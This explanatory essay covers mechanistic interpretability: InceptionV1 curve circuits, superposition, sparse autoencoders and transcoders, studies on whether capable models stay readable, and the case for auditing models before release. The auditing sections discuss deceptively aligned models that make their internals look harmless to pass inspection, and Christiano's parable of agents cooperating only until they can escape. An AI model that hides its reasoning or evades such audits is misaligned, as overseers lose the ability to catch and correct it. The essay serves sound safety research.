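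Since the network is convolutional, the connection from an earlier detector $c$ to a later one is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Before the cutoff at zero, the later detector's total at position $p$ is

$$z(p) = b + \sum_c \sum_q w_c(q)\, a_c(p+q)$$

where $q$ runs over the 25 positions in the grid and $a_c$ is the activation of the earlier detector. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. So the total rises when the earlier detector finds a short piece of curve at each point along the longer one. If the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, and a line bending the wrong way lowers the total. In the grids of a curve detector with another orientation, the whole pattern is rotated.

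This account is incomplete. InceptionV1 first passes the channels through a narrow intermediate layer, and the group multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the cutoff at zero between them. The detectors also have many small weights from other features, whose role the group did not understand.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Optimizing an image to activate one of them reliably produces curves.
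2. The ImageNet photographs that activate one most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Drawings of curves activate it in the expected orientation, but straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
4. When researchers rotate a photograph that activates one detector, its activation fades and the activation of the next detector rises.
5. A person can read a method for detecting curves off the weights that lead into it.
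6. The later features that use it are ones that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. When a person sets all the weights by hand according to this understanding, the result behaves much like the original.

The first argument is weaker than it seemed in 2020, given what Geirhos's team later found about optimized images. But the arguments based on drawn curves and rotated photographs don't depend on optimized images, so a mistake in one argument would not carry over to the others.

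*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) measures how one detector responds to curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves with the wrong orientation, and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each one activated the detector. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and the strongest activations came from curves. However, the detector was active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly. Because weak activations are so much more common than strong ones, most of the curves in the dataset apparently activate the detector weakly or not at all. A strong activation is therefore good evidence of a curve, but a weak activation or none doesn't settle whether a curve is present.

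To decide how much the weak activations matter, the team weighted each activation $a$ by its size as well as its frequency $p(a)$, which gives the detector's average output:

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \int a\,p(a)\,da$$

Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of this average. The article attributes the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that activate the detector by mistake. This explanation has some support, since attribution showed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not labeled as curves, and he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. But this correction uses the detector's own response to revise the labels that were supposed to test it, so 45 percent is a large share to explain this way.

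Simple drawings of curves gave a clearer result, raising the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Color and brightness made little difference. In the same experiment, barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the article calls the detectors fragile. "It detects curves" is a good description of such a neuron, but a faithful program would have to reproduce the fragility too.

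The handwritten version is the best evidence that the group understood the mechanism. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up from simple edges to curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared these artificial curve detectors with the natural ones and found that both responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but it can be described fairly briefly because many of its neurons are rotated copies of one another. The handwritten version does not handle colors and textures as well as the original. It also covers less than 1 percent of InceptionV1's weights, and matching responses to drawn curves is a much easier test than replacing part of the network without loss.

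A circuit for dog heads suggests that the method also works deeper in the network. Over several layers, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing heads along separate paths, and each path inhibits the other. A later neuron combines the two and responds to a dog's head facing either way. This surprised the group, because the network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They also tested their interpretation by editing the network. Olah reported that when they removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. The two paths are only part of the mechanism, because neurons that detect parts of heads also connect more directly to the later neurons.

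### Neurons with several meanings

The biggest obstacle Olah and colleagues reported was polysemantic neurons, such as the cat-and-car neuron that feature visualization had revealed in 2017. The images optimized to activate this neuron show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

Neurons with several meanings make the weights much harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them applies to all 25 pairs of meanings, such as "car front to wheel" and "cat face to wheel", so a reader can't consider any pair separately. A large weight may be useful for only one pair, in which case other weights in the network have to cancel its effects on the other 24.

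The group traced one case of this to a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector. Instead, the car feature is spread over several neurons, most of which mainly detect dogs. The group called this superposition. It can't simply result from the network being unable to tell cars from dogs, because cars had their own neuron in mixed4c. They proposed that superposition saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

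A toy example shows how this can work. Suppose that one neuron responds to poodles and another to beagles, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that a car activates both. A poodle gives $(1, 0)$, a beagle $(0, 1)$ and a car $(1, 1)$. Neurons in the next layer can still separate the three:

$$\text{car} = \max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1) \qquad \text{poodle} = \max(0,\; a_1 - a_2)$$

The car neuron outputs 1 for a car and 0 for either dog, and the poodle neuron outputs 0 for a car. The scheme fails only if a poodle and a beagle appear together, because the next layer would then respond as if it were a car. Real layers have room for far more features, since the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of neurons $n$, while only $n$ directions can be exactly at right angles.

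Superposition is also a problem for the plan of going through a network neuron by neuron. In his talk, Olah asked whether there might be features that nobody sees because each is a small part of many neurons. *Visualizing Weights* raises a similar problem about the weights. Researchers usually look at the largest ones and ignore a long tail of small ones, and according to the article, nobody knew how much of the computation was in that tail.

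### How much people understood in 2020

InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons. According to Olah, by mid-2020 the group understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", with coverage of about 80 percent of early vision, the first five layers. Those layers have 1,056 neurons, so if the 80 percent refers to neurons, the group understood about 850 there and about a quarter of the other 9,000. These are the group's own judgments, and some rest on much more work than others. A few neurons had whole articles to themselves, while many in the early layers had received only a few minutes' attention.

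*Zoom In* says that the work took thousands of hours and had "only scratched the surface" of one vision model. *Curve Detectors* gives a better idea of how much time such work takes. The team expected to understand the ten curve neurons in a week but spent months on them, and concluded that a complete investigation would take a book. They didn't think every neuron would need this much work, because they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance and could usually do the same for other neuron families. That argument is fair if the aim is to catalogue features, but less convincing if the aim is to write a faithful program, which needs the details that took months to work out.

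A full list of neurons would not have completed the translation either, because translating the weights is a separate step. In the same talk, Olah said that no one yet understood any non-trivial neural network. He proposed fully understanding one as a challenge for the field, with InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate, and asked how to define success. About ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects at the time.

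In 2020, some alignment researchers discussing *Zoom In* worried that people might learn to explain 95 percent of a network's weights while the other 5 percent contained a mesa-optimizer or deceptive reasoning. One replied that anything so important would go unnoticed only if the network were actively hiding it. Another doubted this, because ordinary training can produce computations that are both important and hard to untangle. One suggested test was to rebuild the network from the 95 percent that people understood and measure how much performance it lost. Researchers have since run versions of this test on other networks and found large losses.

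### Translation since 2020

Sparse autoencoders are the main response to superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to describe a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a long list:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training typically minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activations while using as few directions as possible at a time. With a larger $\lambda$ it uses fewer. The hope is that each direction then has a single meaning, even where the neurons have several.

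Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tried this on the first five layers of the original network. The curve neurons in mixed3b do not cover every orientation, and the *Distill* group had partly attributed the gaps to "double curve" neurons, which respond to two orientations each. Gorton found new curve features that fill several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton raised $\lambda$. The most carefully studied family in InceptionV1 therefore included features that nobody could find by examining individual neurons. Gorton presents these results as examples from very early work and gives no systematic count to compare with Olah's 3,000.

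Most later work has been on language models, which predict the next piece of a text. These models alternate between attention, which moves information from one word to another, and layers of neurons called MLPs. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced a form of circuit tracing that replaces the MLPs with *cross-layer transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to compute a layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, the features $z_\ell$ that it reads at layer $\ell$ contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

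$$\hat{y}_m = \sum_{\ell \le m} W_{\ell \to m}\, z_\ell$$

Researchers can then draw a graph of which features contributed to a given answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that on a single prompt the replacement can match the original model exactly, but only because it copies the original's attention patterns and adds corrections for the transcoders' errors. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features explain the answer, since the corrections supply whatever the features miss. Without the corrections, the replacement's top prediction agrees with the original's on only about 50 percent of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text. Some of the disagreements may be between two equally good next words, but the replacement still falls far short of Goh's drop-in replacement.

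Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on the corrections. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of influence from the input words to the answer that travels only through features, never through an error correction. The completeness score is the average share of incoming influence at each step that comes from features. On 100 prompts, the paper's best method had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. The two can differ this much because small errors add up along a path. If 90 percent of the influence at every step came from features, only about 59 percent would get through five steps without passing through a correction. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores, about 0.8 and 0.95, on the small language models GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but scores from different models and prompts are hard to compare.

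The circuits that people read can be less complete than the graphs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study that tested circuits of sparse-autoencoder features by replacing everything outside each circuit with its average value. The circuits small enough for the researchers to interpret had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model.

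Image models show a similar pattern. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that transcoders could replace the late layers of an image classifier with little loss, but that replacing all the layers hurt performance. The early processing of image patches was the hard part, whereas in InceptionV1 the early layers had been the easiest to understand. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator and left attention unchanged. The pictures kept their composition and style but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges.

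In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) also raise the question of whether transcoder features come from the model or from the transcoder. They examined 13 public transcoders for language models and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies accounted for around half of all feature activations. The copies also reappeared when researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, while the other features varied more. When they kept only the most active neurons and added a small trained correction, the result matched the model's predictions better than a transcoder did. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, and unrelated meanings appeared mostly among its weaker activations.

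This partly supports the *Distill* group's choice of neurons as a starting point, but transcoders reproduce each layer's output more accurately and pick up fine-grained concepts that neurons don't. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded in about 76 percent of cases, while the best-matching neuron responded in almost none.

Complete translation into ordinary code has worked only for small networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) trains small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks such as copying or reversing a sequence, then turns them into short programs. It checks how often each program gives the same answer as its network. This is stricter than comparing accuracy, because the program must also reproduce the network's mistakes.

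*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match so far. The team gave two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the weights of a network that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout. The models could analyze the weights but not run the network. Each wrote a Python program within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested. The work that took the *Distill* group months for ten neurons may therefore become much faster.

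However, Astra itself had written that Breakout network by designing a strategy and encoding it in the weights, so the models were recovering a program that had been there from the start. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas training makes nearly all weights nonzero. When Goworek's team trained networks on three new games and showed Astra the weights, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

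## Whether more capable networks would stay readable

The *Distill* group learned most of what it knew from InceptionV1, which only labels photographs. The systems that worried safety researchers would be much more capable, so reading networks like code would help with safety only if those systems were readable too. Olah liked to explain his theory about this with a graph that plots how easily people can interpret a model against how capable the model is. Hubinger included the graph in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*.

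### The curve and its evidence

The curve goes down, then up, then down again:

1. Simple models are easy to read. Linear regression, for example, multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so the coefficients show how much each input counts.
2. Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah's explanation was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones that don't quite match anything real.
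3. Stronger models have room for the full concepts and get clearer as they improve. Olah expected this to continue up to about human-level performance.
4. Beyond that level the concepts remain crisp but become increasingly alien, and people have more and more trouble understanding them.

The post's evidence covers only part of the third stage. Olah had found that better models tend to have clearer concepts, and his one example was that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. This was an experienced researcher's impression, not a measurement. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't show that greater capability made InceptionV1 easier to interpret. Olah's explanation for the confusing models was also a theory, though it fits reasonably well with superposition, because a network with more neurons has less need to pack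 several features into each one. The post's predictions about models near and above human level were pure conjecture.

A reader of the post asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve. DeepMind's program had taught itself to play Go far better than any person. Olah replied that he could only speculate without examining it, but that it must have abstractions that human players neither have nor expect. He said the same was true of ordinary image classifiers, from which he had learned a great deal about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could still understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. He expected the final downward slope to consist of ideas that are extremely useful once learned but take more and more work to learn. Researchers later tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor.

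Hubinger concluded that, if the curve is right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not far past it. He thought this would still be worth a lot if AI improves gradually. He also suspected that the final drop appears only when the reader is an unaided human. He thought interpretability might keep rising, or at least level off at a high level, for an "amplified overseer", a person helped by AI systems. He offered no evidence for this. An assistant that can explain alien concepts would presumably have to be a strong model itself, so people would need some reason to trust its explanations.

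### Would the method work on anything but vision?

In the discussion below the post, Olah wrote that critics usually grant his progress on vision models but argue that some other property would defeat his approach. He listed the common examples as recurrence, reinforcement learning, planning, very large size, language, and a lack of visual features.

Olah thought this was a reasonable concern, more so for some properties than for others, and accepted that the work might stall. But he noted that in 2013 nobody had expected so much progress on vision models, and many people had thought that really understanding them was impossible. If critics choose a harder target after every success, they may underestimate how tractable the problem is. He called this only "a small consideration", which seems about right, since past progress is a reason to distrust confident predictions of failure but doesn't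 show how to read a model that plans.

Olah also agreed with a reader who attributed his optimism to the progress he had made and the lack of any principled reason for the progress to stop. He said that his first three years or so had involved many false starts, and that he was probably motivated more by the beauty of the partial answers than by optimism.

### Whether different networks learn the same features

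Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours on one network, so it matters a great deal whether researchers would have to start again with the next one. They suspected that researchers mostly would not, because of a hypothesis they called universality, which holds that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Researchers already agreed that image networks learn Gabor filters in their first layer. These are striped patterns that pick out edges and fine lines. For later layers, *Zoom In* gives two examples of recurring features, the curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The latter respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which helps a network find the outline of an object against a blurred background. The group found both kinds of detector in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with different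 designs. They also saw some low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of ImageNet. Hubinger's post adds that the Clarity team had seen the separate paths for left-facing and right-facing dogs in many networks.

Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks with highly correlated activations, but detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies would also correlate. For a proper test, they said, researchers would have to establish what several features respond to, find the same features in many networks, and check that similar weights connect them. The group had not done this. Curves and changes in fine detail are also fairly basic properties of photographs, so finding detectors for them everywhere is weak evidence about the features in later layers.

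If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and, as *Zoom In* puts it, "hope they stop changing every year". Circuits research could continue in that case, but it would be a poor basis for inspecting every new model.

Later researchers split the hypothesis in two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "weak universality" for the claim that models converge on similar algorithms, even if they encode them differently, and "strong universality" for the claim that the internal representations themselves converge. According to the survey, recurring features, circuits and attention patterns support the weak claim across models and scales. Support for the strong claim comes mostly from measures of similarity between representations, and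 recent studies have found those results fragile.

Much of the recent argument concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on shared representations. One common measure takes $n$ items and finds the $k$ nearest neighbors of each item $i$ in model $A$, $N_k^A(i)$, and in model $B$, $N_k^B(i)$. It then averages how much the two sets overlap:

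$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Other measures compare the arrangement of the whole collection at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the apparent global convergence came from the width and depth of the networks. After correction, agreement about near neighbors was still significant, but there was little evidence of global agreement.

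*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that interpretation because the local measures had compared which items are related, while the global ones had compared quantities such as distances. It uses vision-language models to make both kinds of comparison at both scales. Models with more capacity were more alike in which items they represented as related, both locally and across the whole collection. They were much less alike in exact distances, and the stricter the comparison of distances, the less the similarity increased with capacity.

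This gives some support to the third stage of Olah's curve, where stronger models move toward concepts that match something real. But two models can place huskies near malamutes without having the same neurons or circuits, so someone who had interpreted one would still have to interpret the other. Models could also converge on concepts that people don't share, which would fit the fourth stage just as well.

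### Are better image models easier to read?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the rising part of the curve directly. They had reason to expect it to hold, because larger models have more neurons and so might need less superposition, and because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

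The study compared nine image models, from InceptionV1 to ConvNeXt-B, which has about 13 times as many weights. The training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. Participants did the same task as in Borowski's experiment. For each unit, their reference images were nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

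The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but this made little difference to how well people understood their units. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80 percent of the time whichever model they saw. No newer model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder. With optimized images as references, participants seemed to do worse on more accurate models.

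These were again easy questions about photographs with extreme activations, so the team repeated the test on two of the models with photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which are still unusually strong. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were optimized images. The activations tapered off smoothly, so the drop was not due to the milder photographs belonging to a separate group with its own meaning.

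Nine models are too few to show a trend, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar two images look. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new photograph $q$ and a set of reference images $E$. The references that strongly activate the unit are $E^+$ and those that hardly activate it are $E^-$. For new photographs $q^+$ and $q^-$, which activate the unit strongly and weakly, the difference

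$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

should be larger for $q^+$. The program's estimated chance of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 questions.

These scores correlated with the human results at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units, about as high as the noise in the human answers allows. The team also used the program to choose units in two networks that it predicted people would find especially easy or hard, then confirmed the predictions with 236 new participants.

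The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, and InceptionV1 ranked as the most readable. More accurate models tended to be less readable, with a correlation of about −0.5. But the models' average scores only ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the difference came from each model's least readable units. If this ranking is right, Olah's one example of a clear network was close to a peak in readability, and he was extrapolating upward from there. The ranking would also explain why the *Distill* group had found InceptionV1's neurons unusually meaningful.

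The same study followed one network, a ResNet-50, through 100 passes over its training data. Its readability rose steeply during the first pass, to about 0.93, then fell for the rest of training while its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colors, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognize. This decline is roughly the opposite of Olah's second and third stages, in which concepts are muddled in weak models and become clearer in better ones. However, wider layers tended to be more readable, which favors Olah's explanation that a shortage of neurons causes the muddle.

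### Problems with the tests

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* showed that the test with two photographs can give misleading rankings. To measure how much participants gain by elimination, the experimenters replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which show almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. The ResNet-50 had beaten the transformer by 83 to 80 percent in the 2023 study, but the transformer does better when both are measured from these new baselines. The automated score imitates the same task, so it may well have the same problem.

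Both studies by Zimmermann's teams also looked mainly at single neurons. A stronger model could have clearer concepts but spread each one over many neurons, which would make the individual neurons harder to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* therefore compares features from sparse autoencoders. Participants saw where a feature was active in several photographs, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new one. A score of 50 on this task is chance, and 100 is the best possible. Other participants described features in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

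The study covered six vision transformers and analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the models learned from labeled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks.

| Model | Type | Score for locating features | Confidence in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86 | 3.61 |
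| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, a larger version of ViT-S, scored higher, which fits the rising part of the curve, although people's descriptions matched the features of both models about equally well. All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, though they are about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2 even though they were worst at locating its features, so an inspector's confidence is poor evidence that they have understood a model.

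Task performance did not correlate significantly with any of the readability scores, but a comparison of six models could only have detected a very strong relationship. The locality of features did predict readability, as people understood features active in one small region better than features spread over a whole scene. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2 on readability. Developers may therefore be able to train for readability, a possibility the curve leaves out because it puts everything that makes a model better on one axis.

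The paper suggests that foundation models may do well partly because they have "superhuman" features, which work for the task but make little sense to people. Olah predicted such features in models beyond human level, so a defender of his curve could say that these models have reached its fourth stage. But the curve doesn't specify which human ability counts or how to tell where a model is on it, so almost any rise or fall in readability can be made to fit. The best reading of the image results is that the long rise in readability Olah expected after InceptionV1 did not appear, whatever the reason.

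The CoinRun agents are the main counterexample. Those trained on more levels played better and had more interpretable features. But the agents differed in their training data, not their size, and even the best of them played only one simple game.

### From vision to language

Critics expected the method to fail on language, among other things, and the *Distill* tools do not transfer directly to it. Feature visualization changes an image in tiny steps, but one word can't be changed gradually into another. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that researchers at that time had a relatively detailed understanding of convolutional image models, some understanding of models that combine images and text, and only the beginnings of an understanding of language models.

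The general approach did transfer to language models. Researchers found circuits in them, and by mid-2024 were extracting features from models with billions of weights. This refutes the strongest version of the objection, that features and circuits exist only in vision models. But it is little evidence of how readability changes as networks become more capable, because being able to run a tool on a larger model doesn't mean the model is any easier to understand.

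Size has turned out to be a practical obstacle. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, methods that need little computation give only a coarse picture, while detailed circuit analysis can need more computation than is practical for the strongest models. Newer designs add other difficulties. Many language models now contain hundreds of small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each input. When a researcher changes one activation to see what it does, the model may use different experts in later layers, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the effect. Networks that carry a memory from one step to the next raise further questions about how they store information, although researchers have adapted some tools to these networks with varying success.

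As for Hubinger's amplified overseer, researchers can now give AI systems interpretability tools and have them investigate other models. The survey reports that investigators with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behavior under changed conditions no better than those with only transcripts. A system can also pass some standard tests for tools that put activations into words without having access to the model's internals. More encouragingly, a copy of a model usually explains that model's activations better than a different model does, which suggests that models already contain much of what is needed to interpret them.

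GPT-6 Astra had decoded the handwritten Breakout network, but it did much worse on networks that had learned their games through training. The researchers could tell when an explanation was wrong because the games were small and people knew their rules. They would have much less to check an explanation against if a network used the alien concepts at the far end of Olah's curve.

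## Inspecting a network before release

Auditors only have to find out whether a network has learned something that should stop its release, and they can do this without translating the whole network. Olah put this use of interpretability first, and in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* Hubinger calls it a mulligan, a golfer's second try after a bad shot. Developers would examine a trained model with every tool they have. If it had learned a dangerous proxy, they would throw it away and train another.

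### The steps of the argument

The plan has six steps, and each depends on an assumption:

1. Train a model. It must not be able to do serious harm before training ends.
2. Inspect it. The tools must reveal the flaw, wherever in the network it is.
3. Recognize unintended content. Auditors must know what a dangerous goal or proxy looks like from the inside.
4. Discard the model or repair it. The developer must be willing to give up a model that works well, or a repair must remove the flaw itself and not only the evidence of it.
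5. Repeat. The next attempt must have a reasonable chance of being better.
6. Release the model that passed. It must not change afterwards in ways that the inspection didn't cover.

The boundary between training and release is often blurry. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, gave the example of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained mostly in simulation, but during training it also played against increasingly skilled people, and eventually anyone on the internet could play against it. Shah asked which of these points counted as deployment. The answer hardly matters for a game-playing system, but an audit of a dangerous system would have to happen before the system first interacts with anything it could damage.

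Thorough inspection also takes a long time. In 2018 Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors wrote that an auditor would need hours to understand the many channels that each affect an output slightly. Merging channels into groups makes the job manageable, but it discards information that might have revealed a flaw.

A developer will discard a model that fails an audit only if they care about the result. Olah had interviewed machine learning researchers at leading groups about what would interest them in interpretability, and he reported in the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* that nearly all of them wanted it to show them how to improve their models. An audit that ends with starting over offers them something different, and developers get harder to persuade to accept one as training gets more expensive. Olah thought that auditing would ideally go on throughout development, as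 a lab builds increasingly capable systems, so that it finds problems early.

He also didn't want auditors to depend on luck. The wok and shark findings came from people noticing odd shapes in an atlas. The Clarity team was trying to make inspection systematic enough to catch problems reliably, and it measured its progress with the auditing game, in which one researcher plants a flaw and another has to find it.

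Olah expected the second try to help unless the model is actively trying to deceive the tools. A deceptively aligned model might arrange its internals to look harmless. Behavioral tests are also least useful against such a model, so people would most want to rely on the audit in the case where it is weakest.

### What discarding and retraining can achieve

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the inspection. Suppose that a share $p$ of trained models are bad, that inspection catches a share $c$ of the bad ones, and that it never rejects a good one. The share of bad models among those that pass is

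$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

and a developer has to train $1/(1-pc)$ models on average to get one that passes.

| Bad models before inspection | Bad models caught | Bad models among those that pass | Models trained per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 9% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 20% | 44% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 6.9 |

If half of all models are bad and inspection catches 90 percent of the bad ones, then out of 100 models, 50 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so 9 percent of those that pass are bad. If inspection catches only 20 percent, 40 bad ones pass and the figure is 44 percent. A weak inspection therefore lowers the share of bad models very little, though a developer might feel much safer after it. The last row shows that even a good inspection can't make up for a training method that nearly always produces bad models.

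Repeating the process doesn't lower these percentages, because the developer replaces each rejected model with a new one from the same source, which is as likely as any other to have a flaw that the inspection misses. False alarms matter less. If the inspection in the first row also rejected 10 percent of good models, the share of bad models among those that pass would rise only from 9 to 10 percent, and the developer would train on average 2 models for each one that passes, instead of 1.8.

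The formula treats all bad models alike, but Olah's exception means some are much harder to catch. Suppose that out of 100 models, 50 are good, 40 have learned a wrong proxy and 10 are deceptive, and that inspection catches 90 percent of the proxies and none of the deceptive models. Then 64 models pass, of which 4 have a wrong proxy and 10 are deceptive. The share of bad models has fallen from 50 to 22 percent, but the deceptive share has risen from 10 to 16 percent because the same 10 deceptive models are now part of a smaller total.

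The formula also assumes that each training run is independent of the earlier ones, which often won't be true. If the photographs show more noodles in woks than in frying pans, every network trained on them will probably learn the association, and the developer could keep discarding models without getting a better one. To get a better model, the developer has to use what the inspection found to change the data or the training method. Nobody knew $p$ or $c$ for any advanced system, so the numbers here only illustrate how the parts of the argument are related.

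### Christiano's case for looking inside

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later mentored Hubinger at OpenAI, made the related argument that good average performance is not enough if a powerful system can do irreversible damage quickly. He was therefore interested in how systems behave at their worst. He was more concerned with malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something its makers don't want, than with ordinary incompetence.

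He described three techniques. In adversarial training, a second system (the adversary) searches for inputs that make the model fail catastrophically, and the model then trains on them. In verification, researchers try to prove that no input leads to bad behavior. The third technique, transparency, involves looking inside the model to predict when it would fail.

Christiano saw serious problems with the other two. Verification needs a precise definition of bad behavior, and people can't write one down for the cases that matter. An adversary can always miss something. In his hypothetical example, finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, so searching a hundred times as long would turn up only six or seven more failures. The real world is far more complex than any training procedure and would keep producing new ones.

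To show what transparency could add, he told a story about aliens who simulate human evolution to produce mathematicians. The aliens take some people out of the simulation and give them math problems, and after a few generations of selection, everyone solves every problem they get. Judging only by behavior, the aliens would conclude that humans faithfully solve math problems. If they could look inside people's heads, they might find that people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

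Christiano also thought malign failures would be easier to find than other kinds, because a malign failure takes intelligence. Gradient descent makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part affects the network's answers during training, since otherwise it gets no useful adjustments. So the part that would later cause harm must already be active on the training data, under conditions that happen to keep its behavior good. Inspectors could therefore study the model on its training data instead of considering every possible input.

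If this is right, it would make the job much smaller. Christiano himself called the matter extremely subtle and warned that it was easy to go wrong. One reader replied that transparency would add safety but not guarantee it, because nobody could be sure the tools would show every failure in a form people understand. Christiano also thought that understanding a model deeply probably requires being much smarter than the model. He hoped to get around this with amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them oversee a stronger one.

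Christiano thought that if an inspection finds a potentially catastrophic failure, a team with any doubts about its methods should treat the discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project. The natural response is to create training data that corrects the failure and carry on, but over many rounds this might remove only the failures that people can understand.

### Filan's case for judging before deployment

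Daniel Filan wanted the same kind of inspection but set a higher standard for it. He worked at CHAI, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, and CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) announces a post he wrote on the subject that June. Writing about it again in 2020, he said that most alignment researchers have some blueprint for building a safe system, but that he had none. He wanted people to understand whatever systems others built, and he hoped this understanding would filter out the dangerous ones before they were deployed.

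He used "mechanistic transparency" to mean understanding how a network is built up from its parts well enough to predict its behavior on untried inputs. Most interpretability research instead explains why a model gave a particular answer. A reader of his 2020 post compared that to asking a student to show their work on an exam. The student's account may make sense, but the examiner can't tell from it how the student would handle every other question.

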